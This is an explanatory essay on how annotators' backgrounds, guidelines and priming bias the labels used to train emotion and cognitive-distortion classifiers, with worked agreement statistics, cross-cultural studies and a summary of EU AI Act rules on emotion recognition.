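# Annotator bias in emotion and cognition classifiers, and the limits of consensus labels

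## What emotion and cognition classifiers learn from

An emotion classifier is a program that takes text, an image of a face or a recording of speech and outputs the name of an emotion, or a score for each of several. A cognition classifier labels or scores aspects of thinking. For instance, it might flag the habits of thought that some therapists treat, or score how well an argument holds together. Developers usually build both by supervised learning. They collect examples, have annotators label them, and fit a statistical model to reproduce the labels. The annotators may be crowd workers, language models, or experts trained in the labeling scheme or the field, such as clinicians.

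No instrument measures anger the way a thermometer measures temperature, so developers have to use annotators' labels in place of the truth, both to train a model and to test it. If the annotators made the same mistake in the training and test examples, a model that copies the mistake gets a good score.

Developers try to guard against bad labels by collecting several for each item and merging them into one consensus label. Merging removes much of the error that annotators make independently, but little of the error they share. When every annotator makes the same mistake, it is indistinguishable from a correct answer in the data.

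### One message, from collection to prediction

In an invented example, a warehouse worker types into the team chat, "It's fine, I'll do it myself. Nobody here ever helps anyway." The worker is tired but not especially angry, and the team treats this kind of grumbling as humour.

A developer collects the message along with thousands of others and, to protect privacy, removes names and the surrounding conversation, including the joke the worker was answering. Three annotators get the bare message and a fixed list of emotions. Two choose anger and one chooses sadness. None can choose tiredness, because it is not on the list. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) describes much the same routine for recorded speech. Raters pick from a set list and commonly disagree, and many researchers treat the disagreement as noise and merge the ratings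 into one label.

Here the developer takes a majority vote, the simplest of several merging methods, and the message goes into the dataset as "anger". Had the three annotators picked three different emotions, the developer might have dropped the message. Ohman and Koufakou (2026) note in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that developers often discard records on which annotators disagree, which skews the remaining data towards items people find easy.

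During training, the model assigns the message a probability *p* of being anger. A standard penalty is −log *p*, which is zero only when *p* is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about a message that one annotator in three read differently, and it does so by strengthening the link between anger and phrases like "I'll do it myself". When someone else later writes "It's fine, I'll do it myself" as a plain offer of help, the classifier returns anger at 0.8, without anyone having asked either writer how they felt.

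### The label schemes

The label "anger" came from a scheme of emotion categories, the most common kind of scheme in work on text. Many lists of categories go back to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik; Plutchik's has eight core emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust). Classifiers score better with shorter lists. Ohman and Koufakou cite GoEmotions, a dataset with fine-grained emotion labels, on which models did better after the labels were merged into Ekman's basic emotions. But shorter lists lose distinctions that people make, such as the one between tired and sad, before training starts.

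Dimensional schemes replace the list with scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to agitated, and some schemes add dominance, the sense of being in control. Every annotator might give the warehouse message low valence, while those who read it as anger give it high arousal and the one who read it as sadness gives it low arousal. Dimensional ratings can therefore show partial agreement that would count as disagreement in a category vote.

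Facial action units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. A certified coder watches a face and records which movements occurred, such as lowering the brow (unit 4) or pulling up the lip corners (unit 12), but doesn't name an emotion. Action units are unusually easy to check because sensors on the skin can measure the activity of the muscles underneath. Going from "brow lowered" to "angry" still requires someone to interpret the movement, since people also lower their brows in bright sunlight.

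Cognitive distortions are patterns of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy treats as exaggerated or unfounded, such as catastrophising and mind reading (assuming one knows what others think). An annotator trained to label them might mark "Nobody here ever helps" as overgeneralisation. But the thought may be accurate, and an annotator who sees only that message cannot tell whether anybody does help.

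Ratings of reasoning score an argument or an explanation, say from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The warehouse worker offered no evidence and would score badly. An annotator's own opinions and schooling are probably harder to separate from the thing being rated here than in any of the other schemes, because a conclusion the annotator already accepts seems to need less support.

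### Felt emotion and perceived emotion

The label "anger" on the warehouse message could answer either of two questions. One is whether the writer was angry, which is a question about felt emotion. The other is whether readers take the writer to be angry, which is a question about perceived emotion. A tool that tracks the mood of patients needs the felt kind. A tool that warns people when an email is going to come across as hostile needs the perceived kind. (Recordings of actors add a further possibility, the emotion the actor had instructions to portray.)

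Annotators are observers, so their labels are primarily evidence of perceived emotion. They are evidence of felt emotion only to the extent that observers read people correctly. This becomes a problem when a developer collects labels of perceived emotion and a customer buys the resulting classifier to detect felt emotion.

The meaning of "bias" depends on what the labels are meant to capture. If the target is felt emotion, bias is a consistent gap between the label and what the writer felt. For example, if annotators mark anger in 30% of a group's messages, but the writers report having been angry in only 10% of them, the labels overstate the group's anger, however many annotators agree. Detecting this bias requires an outside measure, meaning evidence that does not come from the same annotators. The most direct one available is a self-report label, given by the person whose emotion it is.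 Self-reports can still be wrong, because people forget, lack the right word, or don't want to admit, for example, that they were angry at work.

If the target is perceived emotion, "anger" is the right label when most readers would hear anger, even if the writer wasn't angry. The labels are biased if the annotators are a poor sample of the readers the tool is meant to represent. This is a real risk, because people of different backgrounds label the same item differently, and three annotators from one university represent a country poorly. Two annotators who disagree about the single dominant emotion can both be right about the emotion they perceive, though not about what the writer felt, so their disagreement is part of what the data should record.

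The same 30% can therefore be an accurate record of how readers perceive a group and a badly biased estimate of how its members feel. If that perception rests on prejudice, a classifier trained on it will accurately predict prejudiced readings. Those predictions may be useful to a sender who wants to know how readers will interpret a message, but they do harm when used to judge the sender.

### Random error, shared bias and what agreement measures

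Random errors are labelling mistakes that differ from one annotator to the next, such as a misclick, a misread word or a lapse of attention. Suppose each of three annotators gets a yes-or-no label wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two err on the same item, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. With five annotators, the figure is 5.8%.

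Shared bias is an error that many annotators make in the same direction on the same kind of item. If all three annotators mistake a blunt style of writing for anger, and such messages make up 20% of the data, the majority label is wrong on 20% of items. The error rate stays the same with five or fifty annotators if they share the bias. Real datasets contain both shared and random error, and majority voting reduces only the random error.

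The usual check on labels is an agreement statistic, and the best known for two annotators is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the fact that two people labelling at random would sometimes agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 messages:

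| | B: anger | B: no anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: anger | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: no anger | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two annotators agree on 80 of 100 messages, so their observed agreement, *p_o*, is 0.80. Each labels half the messages "anger", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose self-reports show that 20 of the 40 messages both annotators called anger came from blunt writers who were not angry. A and B learn this and correct all 20 labels. They now agree on "anger" for 20 messages and on "no anger" for 60, so they still agree on 80 in total. But each now uses "anger" only 30% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Kappa therefore falls to 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, even though the annotators corrected 20 errors.

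This is because the formula uses only two columns of labels and doesn't include the correct ones. Ohman and Koufakou write that annotators "could consistently agree on the wrong label".

Low agreement is just as easy to misread. Ohman and Koufakou had three research assistants label 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with Plutchik's eight emotions, allowing up to three per sentence. All three were women in their mid-twenties and native speakers of English. The two who did most of the work chose the same main emotion 42% of the time and shared at least one label 62% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators and missing labels, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness.

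Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Where one annotator chose fear, the other often chose anticipation, and they split between anger and disgust in the same way. Some of it came from how blank labels were counted. The remaining annotator gave a main emotion to only 184 sentences, which the paper attributes to limited engagement with the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, this annotator's agreement with the others was about 0.08 when blanks counted as "no emotion", and between 0.38 and 0.40 when the comparison included only the sentences this annotator had labelled.

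The case shows how much a statistic can change depending on how empty cells are handled. But one novel and three annotators are too few to establish how much people disagree about emotion in general, and Hemingway's prose is famously sparing with emotion. Because the old man is fictional, there can also be no self-report to show which annotator was right.

### What a classifier expects before it weighs the evidence

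Any errors left in the labels become part of the model's learned priors. A learned prior is a model's tendency to favor certain predictions before it processes the evidence in an item, though people use the phrase for at least three things.

The simplest thing a classifier learns is how often each label occurs. If 5% of the training messages are labeled "fear", the classifier will be very unlikely to predict fear when a message gives little evidence either way. This is sensible as long as fear is equally rare where the classifier is used, but it causes errors when a developer trains on customer complaints and deploys on ordinary conversation.

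A model can also learn how often a label occurs within a group, even if the data doesn't record the group, because dialect, spelling or a first name can indicate it. Bayes' rule shows the effect on a single prediction by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a message's wording is three times as likely from an angry writer as from a calm one. In a group where 10% of training messages are labelled "anger", the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a 25% probability of anger. In a group where 30% are, odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7, or 56%. With a 50% cut-off, the same wording is classified as anger only in the second group. Few modern classifiers do this calculation explicitly, but a model that fits its training labels well will behave roughly as if it did. If the 30% came from annotators who misread the group, their shared bias also changes predictions about people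 whose messages they never labelled.

A language model also brings associations from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. If writers in that text tend to pair certain names or dialects with certain feelings, the model may associate them before it has processed any annotated examples. Counting label frequencies won't reveal these associations, so a developer has to test for them, for instance by changing only the name in a message and comparing the outputs.

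### Where people use such classifiers, and the EU rule

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list uses of emotion recognition including targeted advertising, film recommendations, detecting depression, monitoring pupils' attention, screening job applicants and lie detection. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, in the text that the Council of the EU issued in 2024, cites as reasons the limited reliability of such systems, the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the fact that the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person.

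The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm, though its reading does not bind the courts. Under this reading, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by webcam or voice, but it may track its customers' anger. A school may not use an emotion recognition system to infer its students' attention. Software that detects burnout or depression among staff is banned despite the medical exception. Classifiers that use only the content of written text fall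 outside the ban, so an employer could run one on the warehouse chat, though data protection law would still apply. The Commission's guidelines also distinguish action units from emotion categories, since they count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act by adding two bans to Article 5, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It left the emotion rule unchanged. Biometric emotion recognition outside work and education remains lawful in principle but counts as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. From then on, Article 10 will require developers of these systems to manage how they annotate and label data, state what the data "are supposed to measure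 and represent", and examine the data for bias. A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

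## How an annotator's background changes an emotion label

Annotators usually pick an emotion within seconds and leave no record of how they chose it. Their background can affect each of four steps in that choice: noticing cues, interpreting them by the norms of their own culture, filling in missing information, and picking the closest option on the list. The steps don't always happen in that order, since a guess about who is speaking can change which cues an annotator looks for.

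### From cues to a category

Two annotators can notice different things in the same item. In the warehouse message, one may give most weight to "It's fine" and another to "Nobody here ever helps". Age also matters with recordings. *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which older adults were less accurate at judging emotion from tone of voice.

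Annotators can interpret the same words differently. Someone used to a workplace where everybody grumbles may read a complaint as small talk, while someone used to one where people rarely complain aloud may read it as real anger. Annotators unfamiliar with a dialect such as African American Vernacular English can also misread its ordinary phrasing. Norms also affect how closely people expect a face to match a feeling. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Westerners tend to link outward appearance to inner states, while East Asians more often expect a gap between them.

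The item also leaves out information, such as the joke the warehouse worker was answering. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2026) notes that readers can fill such gaps with their own knowledge of the world. Some of that knowledge is stereotype. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that people typically rate women as sadder than men, so an annotator who pictures the warehouse worker as a woman may lean towards sadness, and one who pictures a man towards anger.

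Annotators must then fit their impressions to the options on the form. None of the three annotators could choose tiredness, and anyone who sees two emotions has to drop one if the form allows only one. Cong and colleagues cite a study in which East Asian perceivers were more likely to see several emotions at once in a face, so a single-choice form would discard more of what they saw.

People learn norms and stereotypes from one another, so three annotators who grew up in the same place may well share a bias and make the same labeling mistake.

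### The in-group advantage

Psychologists have long tested whether people read emotions better in members of their own group. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. People everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance levels, but they did better when they belonged to the same national, ethnic or regional group as the person showing the emotion. This in-group advantage averaged about 9%, according to Cong and colleagues. It was smaller between groups with more contact, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured partly by telephone traffic.

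Elfenbein and Ambady also found that majority-group members were worse at judging minority members' emotions than minority members were at judging theirs. If the same holds for annotators, a workforce drawn mostly from the majority will do worst on minority speakers. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, Laukka and Elfenbein pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultures and listeners from 44, and again found above-chance recognition and an in-group advantage.

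One explanation is that cultures have emotional dialects, meaning small differences in how people show the same feeling. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes a direct test in which Elfenbein and colleagues asked people from Canada and Gabon to express a range of emotions with their faces, as if to a friend. The researchers coded the muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System and found that the two groups mostly used the same movements, with some reliable differences. People from both countries then judged the faces and were more accurate with their own group, especially on the emotions for which the movements differed most. The advantage disappeared for expressions that looked the same in both groups.

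The result from Canada and Gabon counts against the rival explanation that people try harder to read members of their own group. Extra effort should also help with identical expressions, provided perceivers can tell which group a face belongs to.

It is less clear whether the advantage appears in stricter experiments. If a study uses only Dutch faces and Dutch perceivers judge them better than Chinese perceivers do, the Dutch perceivers may be better at reading their own group or better at the task in general. To distinguish these explanations, both groups have to judge both Dutch and Chinese faces.

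Cong and colleagues preregistered their hypothesis and tested 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese perceivers. They filmed Dutch and Chinese volunteers talking about events in their lives that had involved each of eight emotions, and then posing the same emotions on request. Each perceiver watched 64 silent clips and chose one of the eight emotions for each.

On posed expressions, the Dutch perceivers did better than the Chinese perceivers, by about 5 percentage points on Dutch faces and 2 on Chinese faces. Both groups found the Chinese faces easier. On spontaneous expressions, the Dutch perceivers did better by about 2 points on Dutch faces, and the groups did not differ significantly on Chinese faces. These results did not support Cong and colleagues' prediction that each group would do better with its own faces. They add that if they had tested only Chinese perceivers, or used only Dutch faces, they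 would have wrongly reported an in-group advantage.

A shared culture still seems to have made some difference, since the Dutch lead on posed faces was about 3 points larger when the faces were Dutch. But other differences outweighed it. The answer format may be one of them, since Cong and colleagues suggest that having to choose a single emotion suits people who expect a face to show just one. Earlier studies of spontaneous expressions also had mixed results. A study of American and Japanese perceivers judging Olympic athletes found no advantage from a shared culture, while a study of Canadian and Chinese people recalling anger and disgust did find one. Hiring annotators from the speakers' own culture therefore seems reasonable, but a developer can't assume that it will improve the labels.

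### How close annotators come to the author's own label

In these experiments, the correct answer was an emotion that someone had set out to recall or pose. Developers mostly want labels for things people wrote or said for their own reasons. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested annotators on that kind of material by asking people to label their own social media posts.

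Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, covering three age groups, two genders and three racial groups (Asian, Black and white), and collected screenshots of 729 posts from the previous twelve months. For each of their posts, the authors ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three were in-group annotators, who matched the author on age group, gender and race, and three were out-group annotators, who differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts. The researchers took majority votes and compared them with the authors' labels.

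They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the annotators' labels that the author had also chosen) with recall (the share of the author's labels that the annotators found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect match gives 1. Averaged across the emotions, the results were:

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
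|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Matching annotators to authors on all three traits was associated with a rise in F1 from 0.28 to 0.32. The difference was statistically significant when Li and colleagues compared the two groups post by post (p = 0.004). When they scored each annotator separately, it was smaller (0.30 against 0.28) but still significant. On at least half of the posts, the out-group majority picked none of the emotions the author had chosen.

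The gain from 0.28 to 0.32 is small, covering only about 6% of the distance to a perfect match. A perfect match is unrealistic with 28 options, some of them as close as joy and excitement. Some of the post authors' own labels also looked spurious to Li and colleagues, who kept them because nobody can check a feeling from outside. And the post authors reported what they thought the post expressed, which may not be exactly what they felt. Even allowing generously for these problems, a dataset with perfectly matched annotators would still be a poor record of what authors say about their own posts.

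The language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all now several generations old) matched the writers' own labels more closely than either group of human annotators did. Their lead came from recall, since their precision was no better than that of the in-group annotators. In-group annotators did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, and without the writers' own labels this agreement could have been mistaken for accuracy.

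Li and colleagues read the posts that annotators had got most wrong and found causes of error that sharing the author's background does little to fix. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and ticked love, excitement and optimism, though almost nothing in the wording suggests optimism. Many posts came from Reddit discussions, and annotators could not see the rest of the conversation, even if they shared the author's age, gender and race. Many authors had also ticked "neutral" on posts that contained emotional language.

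Readers can also agree completely and still be wrong about what the writer felt. Troiano (2023), in *Where are Emotions in Text?*, asked people to describe events that had made them feel a given emotion, and asked other people to infer the emotion from the descriptions. The thesis includes descriptions for which all the readers chose the same emotion but the writer had a different one in mind.

### Experts from two countries

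Expert annotators also have norms. In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States*, Okur, Aslan and colleagues (2019) had five experts from the United States and five from Turkey label the same 14 hours of classroom data from ten ninth-grade students in Turkey. The experts marked the students, who were using an online maths platform, as satisfied, bored or confused.

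Krippendorff's alpha was 0.585 among the Turkish experts and 0.472 among the American ones. Across all ten, it fell to 0.379. Even that overstates how well the two countries agreed, because it includes pairs of experts from the same country. Ten experts make 45 pairs, of which 25 are cross-country. If alpha worked like a simple average over pairs, which is only roughly true, those 25 pairs would have to average about 0.26:

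$$\frac{10 \times 0.472 + 10 \times 0.585 + 25 \times 0.26}{45} \approx 0.38$$

The same calculation for the three most consistent experts from each country gives about 0.27. A developer who hired only the American experts would have seen an alpha of 0.472, which is respectable for emotion labels, and would not have known that five Turkish experts labeled the students differently.

Okur and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's majority labels. For lessons recorded on camera, the classifier trained on Turkish labels reached an F1 of 0.86 on boredom and 0.41 on satisfaction. The one trained on American labels scored 0.67 and 0.62. So the choice of experts affected both the labels and how well the classifier detected each state.

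The Turkish labels also gave the higher overall score for those lessons, 0.77 against 0.65, while the American labels did slightly better during assessments, at 0.53 against 0.51. The lesson scores are weak evidence that the Turkish experts knew their own students better, though they may have. The overall Turkish score is close to the one for boredom, which suggests that the Turkish experts used that label very often, and a high F1 is easier to get on a common label. All these scores measure how predictable the experts' labels were, and checking which experts were right would require asking the students whether they were bored.

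### The same classifier, scored by different people

Annotators' backgrounds also affect how good a finished classifier appears to be. Ding and colleagues took 500 clips from MOSEI, a widely used collection of short YouTube clips of people talking to camera. Its labels record sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the speaker is. Each clip originally had three ratings. They asked more than 1,000 crowd workers to rate the clips again on a seven-point scale. They presented each clip in four versions (words alone, sound alone, silent video, and all three together) and collected about 15 ratings of each version.

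Ratings differed significantly with the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and education, and demographic effects appeared in all four versions. The accuracy of existing classifiers changed by up to 4.9 percentage points depending on which demographic group's ratings they were scored against. Most of the recent papers on sentiment classification had claimed smaller improvements than that over the previous best system, so a new model could appear to beat an old one merely because different people had labelled the test set.

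The 4.9-point change is the largest Ding and colleagues observed, and an ordinary change of workforce would probably matter less. Averages from a small subgroup of annotators are also noisier, so noise could account for some of the change. But they chose positive versus negative sentiment because it is a simple judgement that background should affect least. Annotators telling anger from disgust may well differ more.

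### Telling annotators who wrote the text

Recruiting annotators who match each text's author is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to tell the available annotators about the author. In *Less Is More?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) tested this with 500 annotators and 250 texts. One group saw only the texts, and the other also saw demographic information about each text's author. The information did not make annotators agree more with one another or with the reference label, except on texts where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative.

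This can be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that in-group annotators do better, because the two studies changed different things. An in-group annotator may have spent years among people who write like the author, and so know what a given phrase usually means. The dialect account attributes the in-group advantage to this familiarity. Reading that an author is a 60-year-old woman doesn't teach annotators how 60-year-old women write. They mainly use the information to fill gaps in their understanding, and most of them rely on a stereotype to do so.

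Weber and colleagues also found that annotators were better at identifying the correct emotion when it matched a gender stereotype, which fits this explanation. A stereotype helps when an author conforms to it and misleads otherwise, so the gains and losses may roughly cancel over 250 texts. It would also make sense for the information to help most when the text doesn't even reveal whether the emotion is pleasant, since annotators then have little else to go on.

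The small size of the effect may also be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues' in-group annotators shared three traits with the author and gained only 0.04 in F1, so a line of text about the author should have an even smaller effect. When Li and colleagues added the author's age, gender and race to the language models' instructions, F1 improved by a statistically detectable amount, but the median stayed at 0.4. Weber and colleagues also tested language models and got results similar to those from people.

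### The previous item and the written guidelines

Some differences between annotators depend more on the moment of labelling than on who the annotators are. Troiano considers the annotator's emotional state at the time, and gives examples of texts on which annotators in the same state agreed while those in different states did not. The previous item can also affect a label through affective priming, in which an emotional stimulus shifts how people perceive the next one.

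Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested whether annotators' recent ratings affect their next one. They used two large collections of podcast speech, one with 890,851 annotations in English and the other with 147,949 in Mandarin. Annotators had rated short clips for valence, arousal and dominance on seven-point scales. For each rating, the researchers looked at the scores the same annotator had given other clips in the previous two minutes, then compared the rating with the average that other people gave the same clip. After a run of very low scores, annotators rated the next clip lower than others did, and after a run of very high scores they rated it higher. The same effect appeared in emotion categories, where an annotator who had just been choosing anger, for example, was more likely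 to choose it again.

Personal habit could explain some of the effect in that comparison, because a person who rates everything low will have low previous scores and a low current score without any priming. But the direction of the effect fits earlier experiments with words and images, in which a clear emotional stimulus shifted people's reading of an ambiguous one towards it.

In the English collection, each annotator heard clips in a random order. One person might rate a clip after three furious speakers and another after three cheerful ones, so priming acts mostly as random error. If a developer gave every annotator the same list in the same order, everyone would rate the clip after the same speakers, and priming would become a shared bias. Shuffling the list for each annotator is an easy way to avoid this.

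Martinez-Lucas and colleagues also trained models on clips with different amounts of estimated priming. The models trained on the labels most affected by priming performed best and had the lowest uncertainty. The advantage came from clips with extreme labels. A developer who chose a label set by model performance alone could therefore choose the most biased one.

Random order also has a drawback, because it separates each utterance from the conversation around it. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues cite a study by Jaiswal and colleagues in which annotators heard sentences either in their original order or shuffled. Labels given in the original order were closer to what the speakers said they had felt, but labels given in shuffled order were easier for a model to predict. Developers could get both benefits by shuffling the conversations while keeping the sentences within each one in order.

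Written guidelines also affect the label, and unlike random priming, they push all annotators in the same direction. They specify whose emotion to label, how many emotions to choose, and what to do when unsure. For example, Li and colleagues offered "unrecognizable" alongside "neutral", so annotators could distinguish a post they couldn't interpret from one without emotion. Without that option, annotators would probably have labeled both kinds of post "neutral".

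Instructions can also change how annotators think about the task. Ding and colleagues cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which asking crowd workers to think about how others would respond encouraged more objective answers. This is close to the right question for labeling perceived emotion, but when the target is felt emotion, it may lead annotators to drop an unusual but correct reading.

Clear guidelines usually raise agreement among annotators, and developers often revise them until agreement is high enough, but a clear rule can still be wrong. If the guidelines for the warehouse chat had told annotators to label complaints about colleagues as anger, all three would have chosen anger for a message from someone who was mostly tired.

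## How experts label ways of thinking

An annotator who labels the warehouse message "anger" has to judge what the worker seems to feel. Labelling "Nobody here ever helps anyway" as overgeneralisation also requires judging whether the worker is right, which the annotator can't tell from the message alone.

An annotator can label a person as angry without judging whether the anger is reasonable. A cognitive distortion, however, is by definition a mistake in thinking. An annotator who labels a thought as distorted is therefore claiming that it is unwarranted, meaning that it goes further than the person's evidence supports.

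### What makes a thought distorted

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats depression and anxiety partly by teaching patients to notice and correct distorted thoughts. Its founder, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, described several distortions in 1963. One was interpreting an event "when there is no factual evidence to support the conclusion" (quoted by Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis (2025) in *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP*). An interpretation can fit this description even if it turns out to be true. Someone who decides that a silent friend must be furious may be right by luck and still have reasoned badly.

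How much an annotator needs to know depends on the distortion. Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text*, give an example from a college student's therapy journal: "Forgot a meeting with my advisor, inconvenienced him – I'm incompetent." An annotator can see from the text alone that one missed meeting doesn't support the student's conclusion.

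Mind reading is harder to judge. Another of their examples is "they didn't respond to my text message, they must be ignoring me". Whether that conclusion is unwarranted depends on how quickly the friend usually answers and whether the two have just quarrelled. To label personalisation, which means blaming oneself for events beyond one's control, the annotator must know what the person could have controlled.

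Definitions of mind reading also differ on what the mistake is. Shickel and colleagues count the unanswered text as a distortion because nobody can know for certain what the friend is thinking, so the mistake is claiming certainty. *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions* (Shreevastava and Foltz, 2021) defines mind reading as concluding that others are reacting negatively to you "without any basis in fact", so the mistake is lacking evidence. Sage and colleagues describe it as assuming you know what others are thinking, often negatively, and don't mention evidence.

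Annotators rarely have the facts they would need to check a person's account of a situation. Shreevastava and Foltz used Therapist Q&A, a public collection of patients' questions to therapists. They point out that a patient's description of the situation may itself be distorted, and that they had no way to verify it. Their annotators marked about 61% of 3,000 entries as distorted.

*Signs of Struggle* (2025) applied the same definitions to 450 posts from a Dutch children's helpline. The annotators, a computer science student and a mental health researcher, had instructions to rely only on what the text explicitly stated and to mark only clear matches. They marked 39% of the posts. Children writing to a helpline differ from adults writing to therapists, which may explain much of the gap. But when annotators are often unsure, their instructions for handling unclear cases will also determine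 many of the labels.

Seeing more of the conversation helps somewhat. *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges* describes a model that detects distortions in text messages. Sage and colleagues report that its F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.73 when it could also use earlier messages. That score measures agreement with expert labels, and the experts also worked only from the messages.

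### Competing lists and discarded items

Sage and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published between 2004 and May 2025 and found that researchers had not agreed on a list of cognitive distortions. Of the papers that covered types of distortion, all included overgeneralisation, 24% included blaming (holding others too responsible for what goes wrong) and 3% included low frustration tolerance. Some researchers treat "jumping to conclusions" as one category, while others split it into mind reading and fortune telling, which is predicting a bad outcome without enough evidence. Psychologists also disagree, and Shickel and colleagues cite published lists ranging from five distortions to 50.

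The list of available labels can affect which one annotators choose, even when they read a message the same way. "Nobody here ever helps anyway" could be overgeneralisation, all-or-nothing thinking or, where the list includes it, blaming. If the form allows only one answer, two annotators who both think the worker is exaggerating may still choose different labels.

Some categories also contain an opinion about the world. Shickel and colleagues' list of 15 includes the "fallacy of fairness", which Sage and colleagues define as presuming that life must match one's own standards of fairness. A tenant who complains about an unlawful refusal could fit that definition. Only one of 1,164 journal passages received the label.

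Sage and colleagues write that studies of distortions consistently report low agreement, particularly when annotators lack expertise. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) is one exception, reporting a kappa of 0.73 for the type of distortion and 0.78 for its intensity. But even when annotators agree on a label, they may not have found out whether the thoughts were warranted.

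As with emotion labels, some researchers deal with low agreement by discarding the disputed items. Shickel and colleagues trained four psychology undergraduates to label the therapy journals. Their dataset of distortion types includes only passages where a majority chose the same type. More than half of the remaining passages were labeled either mental filter (dwelling only on the negative) or mind reading. Sage and colleagues warn that the discarded borderline cases may be the most typical of real life.

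Discarding disputed items causes another problem when the labels describe ways of thinking. Suppose one annotator realises that a patient's fear might be justified and the others don't. A dataset that requires full agreement will exclude that passage but keep one where no annotator thought of that possibility, and the passage it keeps will look like a clear case.

### Why 33.7% agreement is not a kappa of 0.337

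Two annotators independently labelled about 730 of the Therapist Q&A entries, choosing for each the dominant distortion from ten types, or "no distortion". They agreed on the specific type 33.7% of the time, or about 40% counting optional second choices. They agreed on whether an entry was distorted 61% of the time.

These are raw agreement rates, the *p_o* in the formula for kappa, so they include agreement by luck. Shreevastava and Foltz give no kappa, but their label counts allow a rough estimate. About 39.2% of all entries had no distortion, and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the ten types, at about 6.1% each. If both annotators used the labels at those rates, then for the full set of 11 labels:

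$$p_e = 0.392^2 + 10 \times 0.0608^2 \approx 0.19 \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.337 - 0.19}{1 - 0.19} \approx 0.18$$

For the simpler question of distorted or not:

$$p_e = 0.392^2 + 0.608^2 \approx 0.52 \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.61 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.18$$

Raw agreement rises from 34% to 61% when the question gets simpler, but on this estimate agreement beyond chance doesn't improve at all. Two people choosing between two options simply agree by luck more often. So the annotators' trouble probably began with deciding whether a thought was distorted, before they had to tell one type from another. (If the 33.7% covers only entries that both annotators called distorted, chance agreement is about 10% and kappa for the type about 0.26, which is still low.)

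Raw agreement and kappa are easy to mix up. Sage and colleagues list a kappa of 0.61 for a peer-support dataset by Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, while Shreevastava and Foltz describe the same result as an agreement rate of 61%.

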